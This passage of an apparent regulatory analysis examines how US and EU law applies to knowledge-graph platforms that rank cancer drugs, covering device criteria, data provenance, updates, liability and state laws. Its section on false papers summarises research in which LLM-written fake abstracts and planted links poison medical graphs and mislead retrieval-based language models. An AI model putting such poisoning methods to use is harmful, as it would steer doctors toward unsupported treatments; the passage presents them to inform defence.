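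A doctor can review a guideline passage much more easily than a chain of genes, so this design seems to suit Criterion 4. The similar cases are harder to justify under Criterion 2, because a handful of past patients is not the kind of accepted source the FDA describes.

*EpiGraph* (2026) tested language models with a knowledge graph about epilepsy. On treatment questions based on the US medical licensing exam, using the graph raised accuracy by 15.6%, a drug safety score by 12.4% and agreement with guidelines by 14.1%. However, *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), a controlled study of clinical question answering, found that a graph helps only with facts the models did not learn in training. The two results are compatible if the epilepsy graph contained such facts. If the second study is right, a graph will help most with rare diseases and recent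 findings, where the doctor is also least able to notice a mistake.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, found that researchers have mostly tested treatment-planning systems in simulations or on past cases, so evidence from real care is still scarce. One cancer system combined GPT-4 with tools for reading scans and tissue slides and for searching PubMed and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations. It made much better decisions than GPT-4 alone, but the test used only 20 realistic patient cases. If it were a US product, it would fail Criterion 1 because it analyses medical images, regardless of the quality of its sources.

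### Six versions of one platform

Suppose a company builds a platform that uses a knowledge graph to rank cancer drugs. The basic version uses the patient's diagnosis, age, medical history and reported test results. The treatment decision is not urgent. The company considers five variations.

An asterisk in the table marks a result based on the author's interpretation. The other results follow the text or a close example in a regulator's guidance, but no regulator has ruled on this imaginary platform.

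| Version | US | EU | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranked list of approved drugs for an HCP, with sources shown | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, class IIa | Both regulators give a similar chemotherapy example |
| 2. The same list, from a genetic variant file | Device | Device under the IVDR, probably class C* | The file is a pattern under Criterion 1, and it comes from a laboratory test |
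| 3. The same list, shown to patients | Device | Device, probably class IIb* | It fails Criterion 3, and no professional weighs the options |
| 4. A single drug named for an HCP | Device, with enforcement discretion if only one option is appropriate | Device, probably class IIb* | It fails Criterion 3, and one answer steers treatment more than a list |
| 5. A list based on predicted links, with no studies to open | Device* | Device, class IIa* | It fails Criterion 4 and probably Criterion 2, but weak evidence does not change the EU class |
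| 6. A research tool that serves no individual patient | Not a device* | Not a device | It has no treatment purpose in the US, and it fails the EU's individual-patient test |

#### Approved drugs with sources

In the US, version 1 resembles the FDA's example of a chemotherapy program. To rely on that example, the company has to disclose as much about the underlying studies as that program does. Each link in a path from a drug to a gene to a cancer has to lead to its source. The FDA also suggests giving the date or version of a guideline, which the platform can do only if it recorded that information on import.

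The FDA's example is also limited to approved treatments. Drug A in the toy graph has no indication link to the disease, so a platform that followed the example would have to leave it out and list B. Finding new uses for drugs is much of the appeal of a knowledge graph, but the FDA's non-device examples do not clearly cover it. A company that wants to include unapproved uses should ask the agency first.

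The EU's coordination group gives the example of software that ranks all available chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, based on their history, imaging results and other characteristics. The group puts this software in class IIa because it "informs clinical management for cancer, a critical disease". The IMDRF grid alone would suggest class IIb, but the example is more specific, so class IIa is the better starting point for version 1. The same would apply to the FDA's chemotherapy program if its maker sold it in the EU.

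The group warns that its examples do not confirm the final class of any product. A notified body could still prefer class IIb, especially for a platform with a broader purpose than choosing between established options.

#### Variant files, patients and single drugs

Version 2 closely matches the FDA's VCF example. If no laboratory has reported the patient's mutation, the platform could suggest a test instead of reading the file. The FDA's non-device examples include software that ranks treatments and recommends that the HCP consider a companion diagnostic, a test that identifies which patients a particular drug is suitable for.

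In the EU, the coordination group places software that analyses a tumour's raw sequencing data under the IVDR. Version 2 probably belongs there too, because the variant file would largely determine the ranking. In the group's chemotherapy example, a BRCA result alone does not largely determine the output, since the software also uses the patient's history and imaging results. Version 2 would likely be in Class C, because the IVDR generally puts cancer diagnostics and human genetic tests in that class.

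For version 3, the US result is clear. In the EU, the manufacturer must meet extra safety and performance requirements for lay users, and the class is less certain. The group's class IIa example is specifically for professionals, and a patient might read the top-ranked drug as an instruction. But nobody can start chemotherapy without a doctor, so the company could argue that the list only informs a later conversation with one.

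Version 4 could fall under the FDA's enforcement discretion, which covers treatment plans as well as individual drugs. One of the agency's examples is software that creates a recommended treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, including possible medications, for an HCP to review and revise. But the developer of a graph platform will find it hard to show that only one option is appropriate, because the platform normally scores many drugs and then hides all but the first, and a high score does not rule out the others. In the toy graph, naming only A would conceal a drug that a guideline supports.

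A single answer also weakens the argument for class IIa in the EU, because it gives the HCP no options.

#### Predicted links and research tools

Version 5 has the same weakness as the FDA's depression program, whose users cannot open the full study reports. The problem is worse for Version 5 because a predicted link may have no study behind it at all. The platform can show the path behind the prediction, but this only explains why the model suggested the drug, not whether the drug works. An untested prediction is also unlikely to count as independently verified medical information under Criterion 2.

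The company could separate known links from predicted ones, as *BioMARS 2.0* does, and present them as two functions. The list of established treatments might then stay outside US device law, while the list of predictions would be a device. This would work only if the predictions did not affect the order of the established treatments. A small label beside each predicted drug in a single ranking would probably not be enough, because the HCP would still have no basis to review for those drugs.

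In the EU, weak evidence does not raise the software's class, because the coordination group considers what could happen if the software's information is wrong, not how likely it is to be wrong. Weak evidence becomes a problem later, in the clinical evaluation, when the company would have to show a scientific connection, which nobody has yet studied, between the predicted links and patients' response to treatment.

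TxGNN is a good example of version 6. Its input is a disease rather than a patient, and Huang and colleagues state that its predictions need extensive screening for safety and efficacy. US law has no equivalent of the EU's individual-patient test, so its status there depends on whether the maker intends the tool for treating disease. A tool for deciding which drugs to test in a laboratory has a research purpose.

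That purpose could change even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the company offers its research tool to oncologists as a source of ideas for patients who have run out of treatment options. In both systems, a sales presentation about one such patient would be evidence of a treatment purpose. The company would be selling something close to version 5, even if the doctor typed in only the name of the disease.

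## Problems the rules leave open when a graph draws on many outside sources

In the FDA's examples, non-device software relies on practice guidelines, drug labels or clinical studies that a developer can list and a doctor can look up. A knowledge graph may combine facts from dozens of databases, many of them built for laboratory research. Neither the FDA's decision support guidance nor the EU coordination group's guidance on software mentions knowledge graphs, so developers have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply.

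In the US, some of these questions affect whether a platform is a device, while in the EU they come up later, when the manufacturer has to show that the platform works and stays safe.

### What has to come from an accepted source

Criterion 2 calls for verified information from accepted sources, but the FDA has not explained whether a developer should apply this to each link in a graph, each database or the whole graph. A developer could probably defend 20 databases one at a time, but a single database can mix strong facts with weak ones. Checking every link would be more reliable, but the PrimeKG graph has about four million links. An overall accuracy figure would be easiest to produce but least useful, because a graph that is 99% correct can still contain a false link about the drug the software ranks first.

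The FDA's example of software that summarises a radiologist's findings suggests that the test applies to whatever information produces the recommendation. For a platform that follows paths, as in the toy graph, the test would cover the few links behind each drug's score. It could cover much of the graph for a neural network like TxGNN, because each link can shift the numbers that represent the items around it.

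The closest precedent concerns genetic tests. Since 2018 the agency has run a voluntary programme that recognises public databases of human genetic variants as sources of valid scientific evidence. The agency reviews how a database's staff evaluate evidence rather than checking every entry, and it has recognised ClinGen and part of OncoKB. The programme does not cover graphs that combine many databases, but a developer could use the same method by recording, for each source, who reviews the entries, by what rules and how often.

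#### Links that software takes from papers

Such a write-up is hard to produce for links that no person has reviewed. Many graphs contain relations that software extracted from papers. One common tool, SemRep, uses linguistic rules and a medical vocabulary to find relations in the abstracts on PubMed, an index of medical papers (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*). Its output fills SemMedDB, a US government database that held about 98 million relations by 2019.

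Estimates of SemRep's accuracy vary. According to *SemaTyP* (2018), a drug discovery study, 73% of the relations SemRep extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 55% of those it should have found (its recall). *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* (2020) reports that 376 of the 435 relations its searches retrieved from SemMedDB, or 86%, were correct. All the relations that the same searches retrieved from PharmGKB, KEGG and UniProt, which experts curate, were correct.

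An extraction program may record that a drug treats a disease when the abstract says only that researchers tested it. Errors like this accumulate along a path. If errors are independent and 86% of extracted links are correct, a path of three links is entirely correct about 65% of the time. If only 73% of links are correct, that falls to 39%.

Researchers can tolerate this because a laboratory will test the result. *SemaTyP* kept only relations that SemRep had extracted more than once, which reduced their number from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. *Generative AI in drug repurposing and biomarker discovery* (2026) describes a system that adds machine-extracted links to its graph, but its developers do not claim clinical-grade performance for the extraction.

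A hospital product needs a higher standard. The safest approach is to keep extracted links out of the ranking until a person has read the passage behind each one. A company could do this for a platform that covers one type of cancer, but hardly for one that covers every disease. A company that cannot check every link could put the unchecked ones in a separate research function.

#### Entries that refer to different things

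A graph can also contain errors when all its sources are correct. Kokash, Belloum and Grosso (2026), in *Biomedical Knowledge Composition*, give the example of breast cancer, which has a different name and code in each of four medical vocabularies. If a platform fails to match them, it will miss some treatments. If it wrongly merges two diseases, it will link the drugs for one to the other, and each of those links will still cite a respectable source.

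Neither mistake stops the software. If a developer joins two databases that use different identifiers, the software returns fewer matches, or none, without an error message. One defence is to keep a list of well-known treatments and contraindications and check after every import that the graph still contains them.

Databases may also disagree. Kokash and colleagues note that ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, may still list a variant as harmful after a newer study has reclassified it as probably harmless. A platform could average the two into a middling score, but an oncologist would learn more from seeing both claims and their dates.

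It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of 16 medical graphs but did not check the links themselves. The review found that two graphs can use the same source and still differ. ROBOKOP and the Monarch graph, for instance, often take data from different tables of the same databases.

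#### False papers

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deliberately adding false information. They built a graph from 3.8 million papers and used language models to write fake abstracts, each promoting a chosen drug for a chosen disease. Adding one fake abstract for each pair moved 71.3% of drug-disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

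In another test, the researchers skipped the abstract and added one false link directly to the graph. This raised the share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the target disease from 0.3% to 48.2%. The result matters even if nobody attacks a medical platform, because an accidental false link would affect the calculation in the same way as a malicious one.

Two of the three ranking methods were more sensitive to a new link than the third. One of those two, DistMult, is the formula TxGNN uses to turn its lists of numbers into a score. TxGNN calculates the lists differently, so the result may not apply to it, but a developer who uses a similar design should test for the same sensitivity.

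A graph built from unreviewed preprints was also easier to corrupt than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to corrupt, while rare and new drugs were easier to promote with fake papers. Automatic screening helped only partly, since 78.2% of the fake papers passed a strict check by GPT-4.

*KEPo* (2026) extends the concern to language models that answer questions from a graph, including a medical graph. The systems in its tests still retrieved the right part of the graph, but planted text in that part misled them. Citing the retrieved passage would not protect a doctor, because the passage would be false. A developer can reduce the risk by excluding preprints and requiring a second, independent source before a new link can affect the ranking.

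### Whether a path is the real basis for a score

In the toy graph, a path from a drug through a protein to a disease is the reviewable basis that Criterion 4 requires. But when a system like TxGNN finds the path only after calculating the score, an HCP could check every link in the path without reviewing what produced the score.

Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, measured how much the displayed path matters. Their system, XAIPath, lists the paths between a drug and a disease in a graph of 8.8 million links. It then runs its neural network on parts of the graph that contain only these paths and displays the path with the highest score.

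To test the explanations, the team deleted the links in the top path, about three for each prediction, and ran the predictions again. The model's accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.945 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the paths are necessary for the model's performance.

A drop of that size from deleting so few links suggests that the paths matter, although the team did not report the effect of deleting three random links. But the model still separated true treatments from false ones very well without the path a user would have seen, and much of the basis for its scores must therefore lie elsewhere. For the top ten malaria drugs, deleting the path lowered the score by 5.33% on average, and for one of them by only 0.05%. A doctor who carefully reviewed that drug's path would have been checking something that had almost no influence on its score.

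#### Many possible paths

Any path the software displays is also selected from those in the graph. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports an average of 12 relevant paths for each prediction in Hetionet, an older medical graph. The number depends heavily on the maximum path length. XAIPath found one path between diabetes and the drug albiglutide at the shortest length it tested, and 892,956 when paths could be three steps longer.

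The top path can change when the graph changes. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues replaced 10% of the links in their graph, without changing those attached to drugs, and the top path stayed the same for 62.8% of drug-disease pairs. When they instead removed 10% of the items other than drugs and diseases, it stayed the same for 98.2%. After a change to the graph, a doctor might therefore see the same drug recommended for what appears to be a different reason.

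#### Whether the paths make medical sense

The team also compared XAIPath's explanations with DrugMechDB, a collection of expert-written accounts of how drugs work. The graph contained only 82 of the 341 expert explanations they tried. For those 82, XAIPath's top path was the expert's explanation 52% of the time.

A faster version scored 71%, but it could handle only 62 of the 82 cases. On those 62, the slower version scored 70%, so nearly all the apparent improvement came from leaving out difficult cases. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* reports similarly mixed results for another system. Eight of that system's 13 types of path fully matched known mechanisms, and the other five may be new explanations or wrong ones.

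Paths can still help an expert reject a bad suggestion. XAIPath's top candidate for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, was the cancer drug capecitabine, but its developers found no biological or logical sense in the path. Other paths were easy to follow but weak as evidence. One supported using a drug for high blood pressure caused by kidney disease because the drug is chemically similar to an approved treatment. That similarity is enough reason to test the drug but not to prescribe it.

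Plausible paths may also make people trust a system more than they should. Huang and colleagues report that in the small user study of TxGNN, 11 of the 12 participants found its predictions and explanations valuable, and eight would not have relied on its predictions without explanations. Relying on explanations is useful only if they are faithful and the participants can tell good ones from bad.

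No regulator has ruled on whether a path can satisfy Criterion 4. In the FDA's cancer example, the HCP can see studies of patients who took the drugs, and a path through genes and proteins is a poor substitute for those studies. A developer who displays paths should link each step to its source and mark any step that the software inferred. The developer should also tell the HCP if the software found the path after calculating the score, and could show how much the score changes when the software recalculates it without the path. The doctor looking at the malaria drug would then know that its path explained 0.05% of the score.

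### When new data changes the product

Suppose a journal retracts the paper behind drug A's first path in the toy graph. The platform removes the path, and A's score falls from 0.842 to 0.50, below B's 0.65. Nobody has changed the code, but a doctor who opens the same patient's record now sees B ranked first instead of A.

For a platform that counts as a device in the US, the FDA has not explained when new releases from dozens of outside databases would amount to a significant change that needs a new submission. A developer could argue that the platform is only following the evidence, as designed, but a regulator could answer that it now recommends a different treatment for the same patient.

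An update's effect on recommendations is probably a better measure of its significance than the amount of data it changes. A million new links about gene activity might leave every ranking unchanged, while the loss of one contraindication could put a dangerous drug first. The same reasoning applies to a platform outside US device law, which needs no submission. An update that adds a poorly reviewed source could make the platform fail Criterion 2, so the developer has to repeat the classification when the sources change.

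In the EU, it is also unclear whether replacing a major database would count as a significant design change, which would end an older device's exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

#### The risk of standing still

A developer could avoid the question by freezing the graph. *Cross-Domain Text Mining of Pathophysiological Processes Associated with Diabetic Kidney Disease* (2024) notes that the rankings from its system, SemNet 2.0, stay the same for a given query until someone installs a newer graph or changes the search settings. This makes the system much easier to test, but the rankings don't reflect anything published after the graph was frozen.

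Old data are common in this field. Kokash and colleagues describe PrimeKG as a static snapshot from 2022 that nobody has validated for clinical use. *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia*, published in November 2026, used a release of SemMedDB obtained in May 2024. A delay of two and a half years may be acceptable in a search for research ideas, but in a hospital it could mean missing a new safety warning. The FDA expects developers to keep the information behind drug recommendations current.

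#### Changes without warning

Updating also carries risks because database owners don't always announce their changes. According to Kokash and colleagues, they may rename a column without a notice that software can read, retire an identifier without pointing to its replacement, or alter the data without changing the version number. Some important databases have also temporarily lost funding, which left users with outages or stale data.

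If an outside source renames its contraindications column, a platform may import no contraindications and report no error. A patient whose condition rules out drug A would then see it return to the top of her list of recommended treatments.

A newer version of a graph can also be less complete than the old one. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues switched to a newer version of their graph while it was still in development, found that some items and links had disappeared, and merged the two versions. This was reasonable for research, but in a hospital product the same fix could bring back a link that someone had removed because it was wrong.

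Cortes and colleagues reviewed 16 graphs and found that only nine had clearly identified stable versions and only seven had a public place to report problems. RTX-KG2 was the only graph to meet every criterion in their scorecard, even though partial compliance counted as full compliance.

A developer can handle most of this with ordinary engineering. It can keep a dated copy of every source, load each update into a test version of the graph, and run the same set of invented patients through the old and new versions. Before the update is released, a clinician should review every case in which the top-ranked drug changes or a contraindication disappears. For a US device, a predetermined change control plan could describe this process in advance, though the FDA would have to agree to it. An EU manufacturer could discuss with its notified body which results would make an update significant.

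When a paper is retracted, the platform should update the links that rest on it without waiting for the next quarterly release. The platform should also store the version of the graph used for each recommendation. Otherwise the hospital cannot find out which patients received a drug because of the retracted paper.

### Two paths from one paper

The toy graph's combined score of 0.842 is calculated as if drug A's two paths were independent. If both rely on the same paper, a flaw in that paper would invalidate both, so the platform's stated confidence is too high.

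Let *p* be the chance that the paper is sound. If it is unsound, both paths fail. If it is sound, assume that the paths are otherwise independent. The first path still scores 0.684 overall and the second 0.50, but the combined score becomes:

*p* × [1 − (1 − 0.684/*p*) × (1 − 0.50/*p*)]

| Chance that the shared paper is sound | A's combined score |
|---|---|
| No shared paper | 0.842 |
| 90% | 0.804 |
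| 80% | 0.757 |
| 70% | 0.695 |

A's score cannot fall below 0.684, the score of its first path alone, so A stays ahead of B, which scores 0.65, in every row. The doctor therefore cannot detect the problem from the order of the list. If the journal retracts the shared paper, A loses all its support and should disappear from the list, whereas with separate papers it would keep its second path and a score of 0.50.

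Neither the US criteria nor the EU rules expressly require a developer to check whether its sources are independent. The FDA comes closest when it asks developers to describe the quality and robustness of the data behind a recommendation. A platform that showed two supporting paths without disclosing that both came from one paper would arguably omit material information.

#### How one source comes to look like two

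Shared origins are easy to miss because many databases include data copied from others. Cortes and colleagues distinguish primary sources, which hold original data, from aggregated sources, which combine other databases. Most of the 16 graphs they reviewed did not record which of their sources were primary and which were aggregated. PrimeKG, for example, includes data from DrugBank. A platform that imports both could record one drug interaction twice, as if it had come from two independent sources.

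Text extraction has the same weakness. *SemaTyP* drops relations that appear only once, which removes many errors. But ten abstracts may all repeat the result of one trial, so the number of times a relation appears can overstate the evidence for it.

To detect this, a developer needs good provenance, which is a record of each piece of data's source, version and changes. Graphs often lose part of that record. SemNet 2.0 stores its relations separately from the papers and combines repeated ones, according to *Cross-Domain Text Mining of Pathophysiological Processes Associated with Diabetic Kidney Disease*. Kokash and colleagues found that Hetionet and PrimeKG record provenance only partially, and warn that such gaps limit a graph's usefulness in clinical and regulatory settings.

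The source databases often record where each relation came from. SemMedDB has separate tables for papers, sentences and relations, but the aplastic anaemia study used mainly the table of relations. Reactome, a curated database of biological pathways, records the publication behind each reaction. A developer who keeps these details when importing the data can group paths by their original study and count each study once. The platform could also show the doctor "two paths, one study", which is more informative than a decimal score.

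Recording which paper each part of the graph came from takes much less work at the start than later. If the original import didn't keep a retracted paper's identifier, the company may have to rebuild the graph to find out which recommendations the retraction affects.

### Who answers for outside data

Database owners commonly warn against clinical use. ClinVar, for instance, tells users not to rely on it directly for diagnosis or medical decisions without review by a genetics professional. Such warnings are fair, since the owner cannot know what others will build from the data. But if the platform is a device, its maker has to show that it is safe and effective, including any part that depends on someone else's data. Passing the warning on to the hospital does not meet that requirement. Whether the maker is liable for harm to a patient is a separate question.

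#### Third-party software under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the main technical standard for this situation, covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. It calls a component "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) if the manufacturer did not develop it for the device or lacks adequate records of its development. The manufacturer must identify each such component and its version, and plan for updates and the end of support. If the software could cause injury, the manufacturer must also specify what it needs each component to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to harm.

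These duties clearly apply to the program that stores a knowledge graph, but less clearly to the facts in it, because the standard is about software. A false link in the graph can harm a patient as easily as a programming error can. A careful developer would therefore treat each imported database as a third-party component, with a named version, a stated purpose and a plan for when it shuts down.

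The check for known faults is harder to apply to graphs. Software suppliers often publish lists of bugs, but most of the graphs that Cortes and colleagues reviewed had no public error tracker. The developer will therefore have to find many of the errors itself, for example by comparing a random sample of links with the papers they cite. It should check a larger share of the links that can move a drug to the top of a list or remove a contraindication.

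#### Supplier terms in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with suppliers more directly. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies it with an AI system, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For medical devices, this duty and the other high-risk duties begin in August 2028.

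Article 25 does not mention databases. A paid data service might count as a "service" or "component", but no regulator has confirmed this. The duty also does not cover third parties that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Many of the databases in medical graphs are free, so even if databases count, the Act may not entitle the platform's maker to help from their owners.

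Article 10 still requires the provider of a high-risk system that learns from data to document where its training data came from and to check that data for gaps and bias. A company that trained its ranking model on a ready-made graph with incomplete records of its sources might find this hard to do by 2028.

The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file for AI models. A similar file for databases would help, because each database owner could describe its review process once instead of answering every platform separately. But an academic group that maintains a free database would have little reason to do this work unless someone paid for it.

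For now, a contract is the best protection where one is possible. A company can ask a commercial supplier for advance notice of changes, prompt correction of errors and continued access for a period after the service closes. For a free database, it can keep its own copy, if the licence allows, and assign an employee to watch for corrections. A source that nobody at the company has time to watch probably should not affect treatment.

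### Uses outside a drug's approved labelling

Huang and colleagues write that about 30% of FDA-approved drugs later gain at least one new approved use, and that most of these uses were discovered by chance. A graph can search for such uses systematically. A platform that lists only approved uses would list nothing for a patient with a rare disease that has no approved treatment.

The four US criteria do not mention drug approval. Many of the FDA's non-device examples do, including its lists of treatments for cancer and asthma. Its examples for heart failure and kidney failure instead involve treatment options from clinical guidelines, and its arthritis example refers only to the options available for the condition. Guidelines sometimes recommend drugs for uses that the FDA has not approved, so a platform that lists such a drug and cites the guideline seems to have a reasonable case under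 Criterion 2. The FDA has not confirmed this, and it left a related question open at its 2022 webinar.

The case is much weaker when the only support is a prediction. XAIPath's developers searched the literature for its top ten new suggestions for each of 15 diseases and found no reported link for about half of them. For six diseases, including influenza and pneumonia, none of the ten had a clearly documented link. Some of these suggestions may prove correct, but no accepted source supports them yet.

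TxGNN ranks zolpidem, a sedative, first for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that can cause delayed speech, autism and poor muscle tone in childhood. Huang and colleagues first thought this a problematic choice for an underdeveloped brain, but then found anecdotal reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem had temporarily improved speech and alertness in people with severe brain injuries or disorders of brain development. That evidence makes the idea worth investigating, but a busy doctor who saw only the ranking could easily mistake zolpidem for an established treatment.

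Safety information is also scarcer for off-label uses. PrimeKG records more than three times as many contraindications as indications, but a missing contraindication may only mean that nobody has studied the drug in that disease. A ranking also doesn't provide the dose or timing, which Huang and colleagues say would need further work. For an approved use, a doctor can find both on the label.

Accuracy tests in which a model must recover hidden treatments can miss these gaps. Cortes and colleagues also warn that when researchers compare two graphs, a test set drawn from one of them favours that graph, and they recommend independently assembled test sets. For a hospital platform, the most useful test would compare its suggestions with later clinical trials, including those in which the drug failed.

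In the EU, adding unapproved uses would not change the platform's status as a device, but the manufacturer would need clinical evidence for each kind of use it claims.

The FDA's guidance also does not address the labelling requirements for decision support software that a drug's maker distributes, or that someone else distributes on the maker's behalf. If the maker of drug A paid for the platform and the platform ranked A first for an unapproved use, the FDA might see the ranking as promoting the drug, even if the software met all four criteria.

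A product that does less may be easier to defend as a non-device. The FDA's examples of non-device software include programs that match a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications on related topics. A platform could rank the treatments that have approval or guideline support, and separately list published studies of other drugs without scoring them. The doctor would still learn that someone had tried drug A for the disease, but would have to read the study to find out whether it worked.

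## Rules for tools that device law does not cover or seldom reaches

Other rules still apply to a treatment recommender that falls outside device law. In the US, most of these rules bind the hospital, the doctor or the company that supplies the hospital's records software, rather than the recommender's maker. In the EU, nearly all treatment recommenders are devices, so other law mainly determines who pays when one harms a patient. Tools that hospitals build for themselves raise separate problems in both systems.

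### Disclosure through health records software

The US rule that came closest to covering these tools dealt with transparency. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a voluntary programme that certifies electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, so the certification rules apply to most of the market. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

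ONC (2024) added decision support requirements to the certification programme in a rule known as HTI-1. They began to apply on 1 January 2025, according to the timeline from ONC (2023). Certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks.

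HTI-1 did not use the distinctions that matter to the FDA. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a tool counted as predictive, whatever its risk, if it learned relationships from training or example data and used them to produce an output such as a recommendation. A neural network like TxGNN would therefore have counted if a vendor had built it into a patient record. The platform in the toy graph would not have counted, because it multiplies stored confidences and learns nothing from examples. The disclosure duty covered only tools that the records vendor supplied, so a start-up that sold its platform directly to a hospital did not have to disclose anything under HTI-1.

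#### The HTI-5 cuts

ONC has abolished these requirements through its deregulatory rule, HTI-5. HHS published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The source attributes end on the same December date, according to Nonalgorithmic. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends vendors' duties to manage risk and to keep the information up to date.

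The original proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14. ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept this one, even though a large majority of the public comments on it were opposed.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first reason is fair but incomplete, as some commenters replied that the people who actually read the disclosures were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. The third is weak for the tools discussed here, because the FDA does not review software that meets the four criteria for Non-Device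 CDS.

Criterion 4 partly fills this gap, because a company that relies on the US exclusion should already give the HCP many of the same facts. But the FDA's list does not include who paid for the tool or how the company will maintain it. A hospital that wants all 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the model changes. A large hospital system can probably insist on this more easily than a rural clinic.

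Hospitals can also keep their own records of how often staff reject a tool's output. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The pilot concerns payment rather than choice of treatment, but a hospital could use the same count to see whether its doctors ever disagree with a drug ranking.

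### The non-discrimination rule

Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars hospitals, clinics and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The regulation defines such a tool as anything, automated or not, that the organisation uses to support clinical decisions, and it applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that even a paper flowchart for sorting emergency patients counts. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) shows the regulation still in place in July 2026.

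Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable, continuing efforts both to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of the six characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool. Almost every treatment recommender uses the patient's age as an input, so a hospital would have to check nearly all of the ones it uses. HHS can ultimately withdraw funding from an organisation that does not comply.

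The rule addresses only discrimination. If a platform lost its contraindications in a faulty update and recommended dangerous drugs equally to every group, the hospital would not have discriminated against anyone. The inputs test also misses some problems, since a graph built mostly from trials in men might rank drugs badly for women without taking sex as an input. The general prohibition could still apply, though it is less clear how HHS would treat an unintended difference.

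The non-discrimination rule places its duties on the hospital, which often cannot examine how the software works. HTI-1's source attributes would have helped because they covered the training data and the intended patients. ONC has pointed to the rule as a safeguard while removing a source of information that hospitals could have used to comply with it.

### State laws

Several states have passed laws on AI in health care, most of which require disclosure or human review.

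Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, closely fits software that recommends treatments. It allows a health care practitioner to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's medical record. The practitioner must review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients about the use of AI.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a provider uses AI to generate messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law therefore does not apply to a treatment ranking that only an oncologist sees. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 489 has also prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed professional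 is giving the advice.

Illinois adopted a stricter rule in August 2025, but only for therapy. Licensed therapists there may not let AI produce therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans unless the therapists review and approve them.

These laws cover some products that federal law does not regulate, such as a chatbot for patients that uses a doctor's title. They do little to ensure the quality of a recommendation. A Texas patient may learn that her oncologist used AI, but not that no trial supported the top-ranked drug. The Texas and Illinois laws also rely on a professional to notice mistakes, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians could miss them when reviewing wrong answers with plausible sources.

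A company that sells nationally has to check the law in each state. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, told HHS that barriers to using AI in care included worries about liability and an unclear patchwork of state laws.

### Malpractice and product liability in the US

A patient harmed by bad advice can sue whether or not the software is a device. To win a malpractice claim against the doctor, the patient must generally prove that the care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided, and that this caused the harm. The doctor usually cannot meet that standard just by following the software. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes and, in many states, for carelessness in choosing or supervising the tools they use.

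Criterion 4 makes the doctor's position harder. If a doctor prescribed drug A without opening the sources for the software's recommendation, the software's maker could point to the screen that showed them.

Claims against the maker face more legal uncertainty. US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, particularly when the complaint is about the information in it. That may be changing, as in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. For a treatment platform, a faulty method of combining scores looks like a design defect, while a false statement copied from a database looks more like information. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* lists liability for algorithms that adapt after sale as an unresolved question.

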